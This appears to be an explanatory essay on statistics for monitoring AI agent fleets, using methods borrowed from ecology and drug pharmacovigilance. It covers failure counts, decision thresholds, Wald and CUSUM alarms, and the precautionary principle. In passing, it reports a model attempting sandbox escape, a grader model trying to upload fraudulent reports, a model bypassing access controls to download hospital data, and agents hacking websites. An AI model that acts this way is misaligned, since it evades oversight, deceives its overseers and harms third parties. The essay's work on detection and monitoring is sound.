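Some of the growth came from finding more failures. According to TechSpot, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 processors, which cost more than $500,000 a day. AI systems picked out possible cases for human investigators. A company that spent a tenth as much would probably have found fewer incidents and looked safer. A count from a search therefore means little unless the company also says how much it searched and how likely the search was to catch a failure.

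More testing has the same effect. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test that it could not pass any other way. If Anthropic ran that test 100,000 times, it would record about 1,500 attempts. Doubling the runs would double the attempts, although the model would be no worse.

### Publicity and false reports

News of one failure can lead companies to find others. OpenAI's announcement prompted a July review in which Anthropic found incidents from as early as April that it had not known about, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a jump in late July that disappears when they are plotted by the date they happened.

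Even when failures are dated correctly, publicity can raise the fraction of new failures that users report. Suppose a fleet has 500 failures a month and users report 2% of them. If a news story raises that to 10%, reports rise from 10 to 50 a month, although the agents behave exactly as before. Something similar may have happened with medicines in Ghana. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) notes that reports there rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Drugs probably didn't become ten times as harmful in six years, so people may have been reporting a larger share of the reactions.

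Some reports are false. On 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation, according to Forlini. Accidental false alarms are probably a bigger problem. Suppose one run in a million fails, and a monitor scans ten million runs, catching every failure but also flagging one harmless run in 10,000. It would raise ten correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

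People may also file false reports on purpose. A rival or vandal who learns that three complaints will suspend a service can easily shut it down by inventing three. An operator can guard against this by checking each complaint against its record of the agent's run before counting it.

### Why a registry can't supply a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues decline to infer any failure rate from their 487 records. They collected public disclosures rather than sampling agents or runs, so they have no total number of agents or runs to divide by. Developers with good disclosure programmes also appear in the records more often than secretive ones, and hardly anyone reports a safeguard that worked.

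The same problem affects percentages within the registry. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. The largest source, a website run by an independent security researcher, supplied 75 of these records, none involving realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31% (81 of 261), and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). Both figures fall outside the usual 95% interval for the original share, 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

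The share is unstable because it depends mostly on the mix of record types. In the full registry, 179 of the 202 accidents and real-world attacks caused harm, compared with 5 of the 285 research demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the 24% would fall to 19%, although no one would be safer.

Operators can't tell from the registry whether requiring human approval prevents harm, though it may well do so. Harm occurred in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and in 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. But only 25 records involve agents that needed approval, and 23 of them are demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures. Among accidents with no attacker, harm was about as common for semi-autonomous agents (16 of 17) as for fully autonomous ones (13 of 16).

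### Estimating how many failures nobody found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, since they never see them all. They use capture–recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose that users report 20 failures, a scan of transcripts finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The scan found a quarter of the 20 failures that users reported. If it also found a quarter of all failures, there were 15 / 0.25 = 60 in total. The two searches found 30 different failures, so about 30 more would remain undiscovered.

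In general, if the searches find *a* and *b* failures and have *m* in common, the estimate is *a* × *b* / *m*. The estimate is very sensitive to *m*. An overlap of three would have given 100 failures, and an overlap of eight about 38. Matching errors have the same effect, so an operator that recognises only three of the five shared failures will also get 100.

The method assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning the scan is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not users reported it. If there were 120 failures, independent searches that found 20 and 15 of them would have 2.5 in common on average. If the engineers had designed the scan around users' complaints, the overlap might double to five, and the estimate would be 60, half the true number. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If users mostly report failures in one product and the scan mostly covers another,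 the overlap shrinks, and with no overlap the formula gives infinity. Failures that neither channel can detect never enter the calculation, so the estimate would still be 60 even if there were 200 of them.

The channels through which agent failures are reported are rarely independent. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes attacks that outside researchers found and OpenAI had not disclosed. Comparing the researchers' list with OpenAI's wouldn't reliably show how many attacks are missing from both, because the researchers could learn from earlier disclosures what to look for, and OpenAI may know of cases that it hasn't published, as it did with the wiki. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that their channels overlap and aren't random samples, so their 115 duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or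 found.

### What an operator with complete logs can know

An operator that logs every run knows how many runs could have failed, a figure no public registry has. It can trace a report to a particular run, which lets it remove most duplicates and many false reports. Once it knows what a new failure looks like, it can also search old runs for earlier cases, as Anthropic did with its transcripts.

The most useful check is a random sample of runs, because the selection doesn't depend on users' complaints. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 runs chosen at random from ten million and find ten failures. The estimate for all ten million runs is then about 1,000 failures, with a 95% interval from 480 to 1,840. If users reported 50 of those failures, the reporting fraction is about 5%, and probably between 3% and 10%. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*,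 Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for two eye medicines, between spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses and the reactions found by active follow-up.

A sample of that size will probably miss a failure that occurs only once in a million runs. To catch such failures, the operator needs an automated monitor to flag suspicious runs and a random check of the unflagged runs to estimate how many failures the monitor misses. OpenAI has used such a monitor on its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, it reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. It was also consistently better than employees at spotting problems.

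Those results cover only monitored runs. Forlini reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs after the incidents of 2026, which implies that some had not been monitored before. Automated checks can also be wrong about the runs they cover. When an OpenAI model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect.

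Logs also can't always show whether an agent's action did harm. They can show that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether the user had a backup. In some of the cases OpenAI is reviewing, only the organisation that owns the data can say whether the agent was allowed to see it.

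## How many reports justify a change, given what each mistake would cost?

An operator that has corrected its count for duplicates, false reports and unreported failures still has to decide how to respond. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when monitoring should lead to a warning, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown. Weather forecasters have a simple answer to a similar question, and *Predictability and economic value* traces that answer to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

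### Weighing the change against the harm

Suppose protecting against bad weather costs a tenth of the loss the weather would cause. Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that a forecast user should then take precautions whenever the forecast chance of bad weather is above 10%.

The same reasoning works for a fleet. A fault is systematic if it recurs often across the fleet, and isolated if it depends on a coincidence that hardly ever recurs. Let *P* be the probability that the fault is systematic, *C* the cost of the change (including the legitimate work it stops), and *L* the harm that the change would prevent if the fault is systematic. Making the change costs *C* either way. Leaving the fleet alone costs *L* with probability *P*, or *P* × *L* on average. The change is therefore better when *P* × *L* > *C*, or *P* > *C*/*L*. If *C* is larger than *L*, the change isn't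 justified even when the fault is certain to be systematic. The rule ignores the harm from an isolated fault, which in the example below is a hundredth of *L*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for releasing a model. If releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. For a fleet, a needless change costs *C* and a missed one costs *L* − *C*, so the operator should act when the odds of a systematic fault exceed *C*/(*L* − *C*), which is the same as its probability exceeding *C*/*L*.

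*L* has to include the harm from every copy. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that most rules for AI incidents apply to each incident separately, while the EU requires financial firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together rate 4 or 5.

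*L* should also exclude any harm that the change wouldn't prevent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) calculates the effect of restarting an agent when an alarm predicts failure. If the alarm is right 90% of the time, restarting can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the fresh attempt succeeds. An operator considering a rollback therefore also needs to know how often the earlier version fails.

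### One day of reports

This example uses invented figures. A fleet does 10 million tasks a day. An isolated fault causes one failure per 100 million tasks, or 0.1 a day, while a systematic fault causes one per million, or 10 a day. Users report 5% of failures, so the operator receives an average of 0.005 reports a day if the fault is isolated and 0.5 if it is systematic. Based on earlier faults, the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the current one is systematic.

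After one day the operator has one report. By the Poisson formula, the chance of exactly one report is 30% if the fault is systematic and 0.5% if it is isolated, so the report is 61 times as likely under a systematic fault. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 61 gives 3.2 to 1, or a 76% probability that the fault is systematic. A second report on the same day would multiply the odds by another 100, because a systematic fault produces reports 100 times as fast.

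| Reports in one day | Chance that the fault is systematic, if users report 5% of failures | The same, if they report every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 76% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 2.6% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | 73% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

If every failure is reported, a single report is strong evidence that the fault is isolated, because a systematic fault would have produced about ten reports. Kaur finds the same effect in safety tests. When a test of 520 prompts is used to compare a harm rate with half that rate, one harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate if the higher one is above about 0.27%.

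Now suppose that each failure costs $1,000 and that a proper repair is ten days away. A systematic fault would cause 100 failures in that time, so a change that prevented them all would have an *L* of $100,000. The threshold count, the number of reports at which acting becomes better than waiting, then depends on the price of the change:

- A change that costs $1,000 has a *C*/*L* of 0.01. The operator should make it with no reports at all, because even after a quiet day the probability is 3.1%.
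- A change that costs $50,000 has a *C*/*L* of 0.5 and needs one report.
- A change that costs $90,000 has a *C*/*L* of 0.9 and needs two.

In general, the threshold is the smallest whole number *k*, starting from zero, for which *k* × ln(100) is greater than ln(*C*/(*L* − *C*)) + ln(19) + 0.495. The 100 is the ratio of the two failure rates, the 19 comes from the prior odds, and the 0.495 is the difference between the expected numbers of reports.

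### How far to trust the 76%

The reporting fraction matters less than it appears to in the table, as long as it is small. After one report, the probability of a systematic fault is 80% if users report 3% of failures and 66% if they report 10%. One report no longer justifies the $50,000 change if users report more than about 17% of failures, and above 47% it makes a systematic fault less likely than it was before the report. An operator that knows only that most failures go unreported can still use the first report, but one that has just added a good automatic monitor has to recalculate its thresholds.

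False reports weaken the evidence more. Suppose one false report arrives every ten days, whether the fault is systematic or isolated. The expected number of reports per day is then 0.6 with a systematic fault and 0.105 with an isolated one, a ratio of about 6 instead of 100. One report now raises the probability of a systematic fault to only 15%, two raise it to 51%, and justifying the $90,000 change takes four reports instead of two. Checking a complaint against the agent's logs before counting it can therefore be worth as much as two further complaints.

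A second report multiplies the odds by 100, which outweighs most disagreements about the prior. If the operator had started from a prior of 0.1% instead of 5%, one report would have raised the probability to only 6%, but two would still have raised it to 86%.

The calculation also allows only two failure rates, but a real fault could cause failures at other rates, such as one in ten million tasks or one in ten thousand. An operator can spread the prior over many rates, as with the gamma distribution, and compare *C* with the average harm over all of them. Two rates are enough to show why the answer is so often one or two reports. Each genuine report is very strong evidence when the rates that would call for different decisions are 100 times apart.

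### A threshold for each step

Operators can usually choose among several changes, and they should choose a drastic one over a milder one only if the added benefit justifies the extra cost. The table compares four steps for the same fleet over the ten days before the repair, using invented costs.

| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if the fault is systematic | Extra cost divided by extra harm prevented | Reports needed |
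|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the target of each deletion | $500 | $50,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Block deletions outside the project folder | $15,500 | $80,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Withdraw the deletion tool | $33,500 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Suspend the service | $10 million | $100,000 | No extra harm prevented | Never |

The block already prevents most of the harm. Withdrawing the tool as well costs another $18,000 to prevent another $20,000 of harm, which is worthwhile only if the fault is at least 90% likely to be systematic. Comparing withdrawal with doing nothing gives a *C*/*L* of 0.34, which would make one report seem enough, but that comparison ignores the harm the block already prevents.

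Suspension can make sense when the operator can't tell which tool is at fault, because milder steps may then prevent nothing. But if suspension costs $10 million and there has been only one report, it is worthwhile only if each failure costs more than about $131,000.

The same approach applies to automatic monitors. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor with two settings. The strict setting caught only 11.3% of failures, but every alarm was correct, so it suits an automatic response such as resetting the agent. The looser setting caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which is good enough for alerting a person.

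### When to wait for more information

Waiting can be better than either acting or dismissing the fault if the operator will learn something in the meantime. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth its cost and risk only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

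For the fleet, the equivalent of a test is a search of the logs. Suppose that it takes a day, costs $2,000 and catches every failure. If the fault is systematic, a search of one day's tasks should find about ten failures, and if it is isolated, probably only the one already reported. The search would therefore come close to settling the question. Take the $50,000 change again, and suppose that it costs $5,000 a day and prevents $10,000 of harm a day if the fault is systematic. After one report, with the probability at 76%, the operator can expect these costs over the ten days:

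| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $76,200 |
| Make the change for all ten days | $50,000 |
| Search for a day without the change, then decide | $43,900 |
| Make the change for a day while searching, then decide | $41,300 |

After one report, the best choice is to make the change at once and start looking for a reason to undo it. With these costs, the search is worthwhile when the probability is between 4.4% and 95.6%, and the operator should make the change during the search if the probability is above 50%. After a quiet day the probability is 3.1%, so the operator should do nothing. After two reports it is 99.7%, so the operator should make the change without searching.

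This depends on being able to undo the change. If making it committed the operator to the full cost, perhaps because customers would move to a competitor and not come back, one report would no longer be enough. The operator would do better to search first unless the probability was above 87%. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open while information arrives the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that someone could clear for farming. If the owner waits, clearing the forest later is worth 140 in total, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who clears the forest immediately gives up the chance of getting the 320.

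Irreversibility can also be a reason to act. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where money spent on controls can't be recovered, but the climate damage they would have prevented is also irreversible. Files deleted without a backup can't be recovered either, which is a reason to put a temporary block in place during the investigation.

The OECD also notes that delay has no benefit if the uncertainty can't be resolved. In the example, waiting for more user reports resolves little of it. After one report, a day without another lowers the probability that the fault is systematic only from 76% to 66%, and it takes three such days to bring it below 50%. If the fault is systematic, about 30 more failures will have happened by then.

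### When one failure can cost more than all the others

So far we have assumed that every failure costs $1,000. Real losses vary, so the operator needs to know the average loss, and an estimate based on a handful of cases may be far too low. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish thin-tailed harms, where no single event adds much to the total, from fat-tailed harms, where the largest event can account for most of it.

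Suppose every failure costs at least $100 and the chance of a failure costing more than *x* dollars is (100/*x*)^1.1. Half of all failures cost less than $188, but the average is $1,100 because a very few cost millions. About 93% of failures cost less than the average. An operator that has seen three failures has an 80% chance of having seen none that cost more than the average.

The true expected cost of 100 failures is $110,000, which makes *C*/*L* 0.45, so one report is enough to justify the $50,000 change. If this operator treats $188 as the usual cost, it will expect 100 failures to cost only $18,800 and conclude that the change can never be worthwhile. The severity of the first few failures is therefore a poor guide to *L*, and it is better to ask what the agent could have reached with its permissions. If an agent wiped an empty folder while it had access to the production database,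 that failure should be grouped with the expensive ones.

Limiting the worst case can also be cheaper than preventing failures. If permissions or backups limited any single loss to $10,000, the average loss would fall from $1,100 to about $470, and the $50,000 change would no longer be worth making. Without such a limit, the average loss would be infinite if the exponent were 1 or less instead of 1.1. *C*/*L* would then be zero for every change, so the rule would justify every change before any failure had happened.

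### Reports that arrive over time

An operator usually reviews failure reports every day, but a standard significance test is designed for a single look. If the operator repeats a 5% test every morning, an isolated fault will eventually trigger it by chance. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a test that allows for repeated looks.

Wald's test uses a running score, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the record so far is if the fault is systematic than if it is isolated. In the example, each report adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to the score. Each day subtracts about 0.5, which is the difference between the 0.5 reports a day expected from a systematic fault and the 0.005 expected from an isolated one.

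The operator chooses two error rates. Let α be the chance of acting on an isolated fault and β the chance of dismissing a systematic one. The operator acts when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), dismisses the fault when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise keeps watching. With an α of 1% and a β of 10%, the bounds are 4.5 and −2.3. This leads to the following rule:

- If nobody reports a failure for 4.6 days, dismiss the fault.
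- If a report arrives in the first five hours, act at once, because the score has hardly fallen before the report adds 4.6.
- If the first report arrives between those times, keep watching. Act if a second one arrives within nine and a half days of the start.

If the fault is systematic, the test takes 3.4 days on average, during which about 34 failures happen and one or two are reported. The false-alarm rate is closer to 0.2% than to the permitted 1%, because a second report usually takes the score well past the bound. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same test to check whether an updated agent has become worse. A fixed-size test would have needed about 109 trials for that check.

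Wald's score leaves out the prior. An operator that started from a prior of 5% and reached the upper bound of 4.5 would put the probability of a systematic fault at 83%. Error rates of 1% and 10% therefore suit a change with a *C*/*L* of about 0.83. With those rates, the operator would wait too long to impose a temporary block with a low *C*/*L*, and would sometimes act too soon on a change with a *C*/*L* of 0.9.

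A sequential test can also be too slow to help. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran one on recordings of agents that had only four episodes left. The test compared a violation rate of 5% with one of 50%, so each violation added 2.3 to the score. The alarm sounded at 3.0, which took at least two violations, and unmonitored agents committed an average of only two across all four episodes. The paper concludes that over such short periods an operator also needs limits on access and checks while the agent is running.

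### Faults that begin later

Wald's test assumes that the fault has been either systematic or isolated from the start, but in a fleet it can suddenly change from one to the other. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes, including model updates, new kinds of users, and changes in the tools or documents that a model retrieves. A long quiet period before such a change would be misleading. If the operator never stopped the test, 100 days without a report would bring the Wald score to about −50, and a dozen reports in quick succession would then be needed to raise it to the bound.

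The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by keeping the score from falling below zero. Days without reports can therefore offset earlier reports but not later ones. Suppose the operator sets the alarm at 5. One report takes the score from zero to 4.6, and it falls back to zero over the next nine days if no others arrive. A second report within about eight and a half days of the first takes the score past 5, so the rule amounts to acting on two reports in roughly that time.

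The usual way to judge such a rule is to compare how long it takes to detect a real change with how long it runs between false alarms. If the fault becomes systematic, this rule raises the alarm after about four days, or 40 failures. If the fault stays isolated, it raises a false alarm about once every 14 years. Raising the alarm level lengthens both times, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises operators to consider the consequences of false alarms and late detection when choosing their monitoring tests.

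In theory, CUSUM is close to the fastest possible method, but only if the operator knows how the data behave before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. A version that assumed the data followed bell curves had a delay of 41 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3.

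Settings may not carry over to another model either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect long conversations in which the model's performance drifted. Without retuning, the rule caught only 6 of 18 with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. An operator that replaces the model behind its fleet should expect to recalibrate its alarms.

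### Watching thousands of failure classes

One false alarm in 14 years is acceptable for a single failure class, but an operator that applies the same rule to 1,000 classes will get a false alarm every five days, and with 10,000 classes it will get two a day. If each false alarm led to a fleet-wide block, the blocks could easily do more harm than the faults.

Requiring a third report makes false alarms much rarer. If the operator raises the alarm level from 5 to 9.5, an alarm requires three reports within about nine days, and 1,000 classes together produce a false alarm about once in seven months. Detecting a systematic fault then takes just over six days instead of four, and about 20 more failures occur before it is detected. For a class in which each failure does serious damage, the operator can keep the lower level and accept more false alarms.

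Treating every class separately can waste evidence, since a bad update may cause a few extra failures in many classes at once. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes a method in which evidence from several streams of data lowers the threshold for declaring a change, so that streams with weaker evidence can count too. The operator also has to choose whether to limit the chance of even one false alarm or the expected number of false alarms. Limiting the expected number is more practical when an alarm only starts an investigation.

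The same problem arises within a single task if a monitor checks the agent at every step. With 50 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, warns that the false-alarm rate per check doesn't reveal the rate per task. Gao also shows that a monitor can score well on a standard accuracy measure and still miss many cases. A monitor that read a model's internal activity scored 0.957, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless cases, it caught 64% of the cases it was meant to find. A fleet with 10 million tasks a day couldn't use it to block anything, because it could wrongly stop half a million of them.

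### The case for precaution

Some people think weighing the harm from each mistake in this way is wrong for the worst risks. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a suspect activity. Taleb and colleagues defend it for harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be reversed, which they call ruin. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local, recoverable harm.

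Their main argument is that repetition makes a small risk large. Someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin every day for 10,000 days has a 63% chance of being ruined. They also argue that the evidence will come too late, because no one's record shows ruin until it happens. And since ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

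Deleted home directories clearly don't meet this standard. An agent that could copy itself to other systems or disable a power grid might come closer. The copies in a fleet also share weaknesses, and Taleb and colleagues say this kind of connection turns small shocks into very large ones. Waiting for two or three reports of a failure that severe makes no sense, because the first failure could be ruinous.

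Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule that forbids every risky step forbids both. For example, suspending a fleet of agents that repair security flaws would leave those flaws open to attackers. Treating ruin as infinitely costly makes the problem worse. If suspending and continuing both carry some tiny chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected cost, and comparing expected costs gives no reason to prefer either. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies to the charge of paralysis and discusses how precautionary laws can account for such trade-offs.

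Sunstein's objection is persuasive for most agent failures, where an operator can roughly estimate the costs of both acting and waiting. It is weaker when the worst outcome of one choice is permanent and the worst outcome of the other is a few days of lost work. The operator can handle that case by giving *L* a very large but finite value. If ruin would cost $1 trillion and suspending the service costs $10 million, suspension is worthwhile when it prevents a chance of ruin above one in 100,000. The operator must still estimate a very small probability, but not every imaginable disaster would justify shutting down the fleet.

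A milder form of the principle is consistent with the *C*/*L* rule. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Taleb and colleagues quote, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Similarly, the operator in the example makes the $1,000 change even when it is 97% sure that the fault is isolated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lead to harmful policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. Operators often face a milder dilemma because they can choose a cheap change, undo it later and search their own logs.

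A high burden of proof can also be hard to meet. Suppose an operator will lift a suspension only once the evidence against a systematic fault is 100 times stronger. Because a suspended fleet produces no evidence, the operator would have to run about 4.7 million test tasks without a failure, or let some copies go back to work.

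## How do drug regulators decide that a few reports mean something?

The operator in these examples knew how many tasks its fleet had done, but drug regulators seldom have an equivalent figure. Once a medicine is on sale, they rely heavily on spontaneous reports, the reports of suspected side effects described earlier. EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, received about 1.32 million of them in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

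Like the public registry of agent incidents, the database has no denominator, because it doesn't record how many people took each drug. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) point out in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* that nobody can work out from the reports alone how common a reaction is. Regulators therefore compare reports with other reports.

### Comparing shares of reports

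The usual method is disproportionality analysis. An analyst checks whether one kind of reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. Operators can do the same with agents and their tools. Suppose an operator has 10,000 failure reports, of which 100 concern a tool that synchronises files. Four of those 100 reports (4%) are about deleted data, compared with 40 of the 9,900 reports about other tools (about 0.4%).

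| | Deleted data | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sync tool | 4 (*a*) | 96 (*b*) | 100 |
| All other tools | 40 (*c*) | 9,860 (*d*) | 9,900 |

If deletions were spread evenly over all reports, the sync tool would have 100 × 44 / 10,000 = 0.44 deletion reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes four common ways to measure how far the actual count exceeds the expected one.

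| Measure | Definition | Here | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | *a*/(*a* + *b*) divided by *c*/(*c* + *d*) | 9.9 | At least 2, or lower 95% limit above 1 |
| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (*a* × *d*)/(*b* × *c*) | 10.3 | Lower 95% limit above 1 |
| Information component (IC) | Base-2 logarithm of observed/expected | 3.2 | Lower 95% limit above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes score (EBGM) | Observed/expected, adjusted using the whole database | Depends on the database | Lower 90% limit at least 2 |

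The best-known screening rule, from Evans, Waller and Davis's *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), flags a drug and a reaction if there are at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the tool and the type of failure were unrelated. With *N* reports in all, it equals *N* × (*ad* − *bc*)² divided by the product of the two row totals and the two column totals. A value of 4 is close to the cutoff for the usual 5% significance level. The sync tool's chi-squared is 29, or 22 with a standard correction for small counts, so four reports are enough to flag it.

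The minimum of three cases matters more than it seems to. If the sync tool had one deletion report in 100 and all the other tools together had one in 9,900, the PRR would be 99 and chi-squared 49. A single complaint would easily pass both tests, and only the minimum count would stop it from raising a flag.

Evans and colleagues tried the rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK, using reports from 1996 to 1998. The rule flagged 481 combinations of drug and reaction. About 70% were known side effects, and another 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses. That left 17%, or roughly 80 combinations, to investigate.

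### Shrinking small counts

A ratio based on one or two reports can be enormous by accident. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1, and pulls harder when there are fewer reports behind it. For the IC, analysts usually add half a report to both the observed and the expected count, as in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*. The effect on three combinations that all have the same raw ratio is very uneven:

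| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 95 |

Adding the half reports is the same as using the gamma prior described earlier, with *a* and *b* both set to 0.5 and the expected count in place of the number of tasks. For the sync tool, shrinkage cuts the ratio from 9.1 to 4.8 and the IC from 3.2 to 2.3. The lower limit of the IC is 0.5, so the tool is still flagged.

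The empirical Bayes score is similar but estimates the prior from all the combinations in the database. If most of them have ratios near 1, a new combination with four reports needs a very large excess to stand out. If the estimated prior were the same as the IC's, the lower 90% limit for the sync tool would be 1.8, just short of the required 2. The same four reports would pass one test but fail another, so an operator should choose its measure before looking at the data. The ovarian cancer paper instead accepted a signal if it met any one of three rules, which makes false alarms more likely.

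### How the ratio can mislead

A tool can have a high PRR without being dangerous. Suppose the fleet did ten million tasks, one million of them with the sync tool. The sync tool then has four reported data deletions per million tasks and the other tools have 4.4, so the sync tool is slightly safer than average. Its PRR is 9.9 only because it rarely causes any other kind of complaint. An operator that has logged how many tasks used each tool should compare the rates and use the PRR only where it can't.

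The ratio can also hide a real problem. If a news story prompts 400 more people to report deletions by other tools, those tools will have 440 such reports out of 10,300. The sync tool's PRR then drops from 9.9 to 0.94, even though neither the tool nor its reports have changed. Drug safety researchers call this masking or competition bias. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues looked for it in the French database in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals* (2010). The European Medicines Agency has more recently assessed how much the large number of COVID-19 reports masked other signals.

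This method also misses faults that affect everything at once. If an update makes every kind of failure ten times as common with every tool, all the shares stay the same, and so do the ratios. A count over time would show the increase. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a test of this approach, which compares monthly counts of each reaction to each substance in EudraVigilance. For a fleet that receives a new model all at once, a count divided by the number of tasks is the more important of the two alarms.

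### How many reports could be coincidence?

Some people who take a drug fall ill for unrelated reasons. In *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting*, Bégaud and colleagues (1994) calculated how many reports of such illnesses to expect. They multiplied the background risk of the illness by the number of patients treated and the share of cases that get reported. They then used the Poisson distribution to find the largest number of reports that could plausibly be coincidental. In most realistic situations, that number was between one and three.

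*Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* gives the background risk of toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin reaction mentioned earlier, as 1.2 in a million. If a million people take a drug and doctors report a tenth of the cases, the expected number of coincidental reports is 0.12. The chance of one or more is 11%, two or more 0.7%, and three or more about one in 3,800. Bégaud and colleagues regard more than three reports of an illness this rare as a strong warning.

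The argument fails for common conditions. The paper on dopamine agonists, a group of drugs for Parkinson's disease and some other disorders, found four reports in 2004 that linked them to hypersexuality. It puts the background risk of hypersexuality at 5%. By the same arithmetic, a million patients would produce 5,000 coincidental reports. The real number would be far lower because few people would think to report hypersexuality, but a count of four alone is still not evidence that the drugs cause it.

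With agents, the equivalent coincidence is a user blaming the agent for a problem it didn't cause. Suppose five million people use a coding agent each week, one in a million of them loses a folder that week for an unrelated reason, and a tenth of those blame the agent. The operator should expect 0.5 mistaken reports a week. The chance of getting three or more in a given week is 1.4%, but over four weeks it rises to 32%. A minimum of three reports therefore means little unless the operator also fixes the period for counting them and knows how many mistaken reports to expect.

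### Repeated looks at vaccine data

Bégaud's calculation applies to a single look at the data. To monitor vaccines, US researchers needed a test they could repeat every week, so Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It builds on Wald's test, which requires the analyst to specify in advance how much more common the reaction would be if the vaccine caused it. The earlier example, for instance, assumed that a systematic fault was 100 times as frequent as an isolated one. Kulldorff's version instead uses whichever increase best fits the data.

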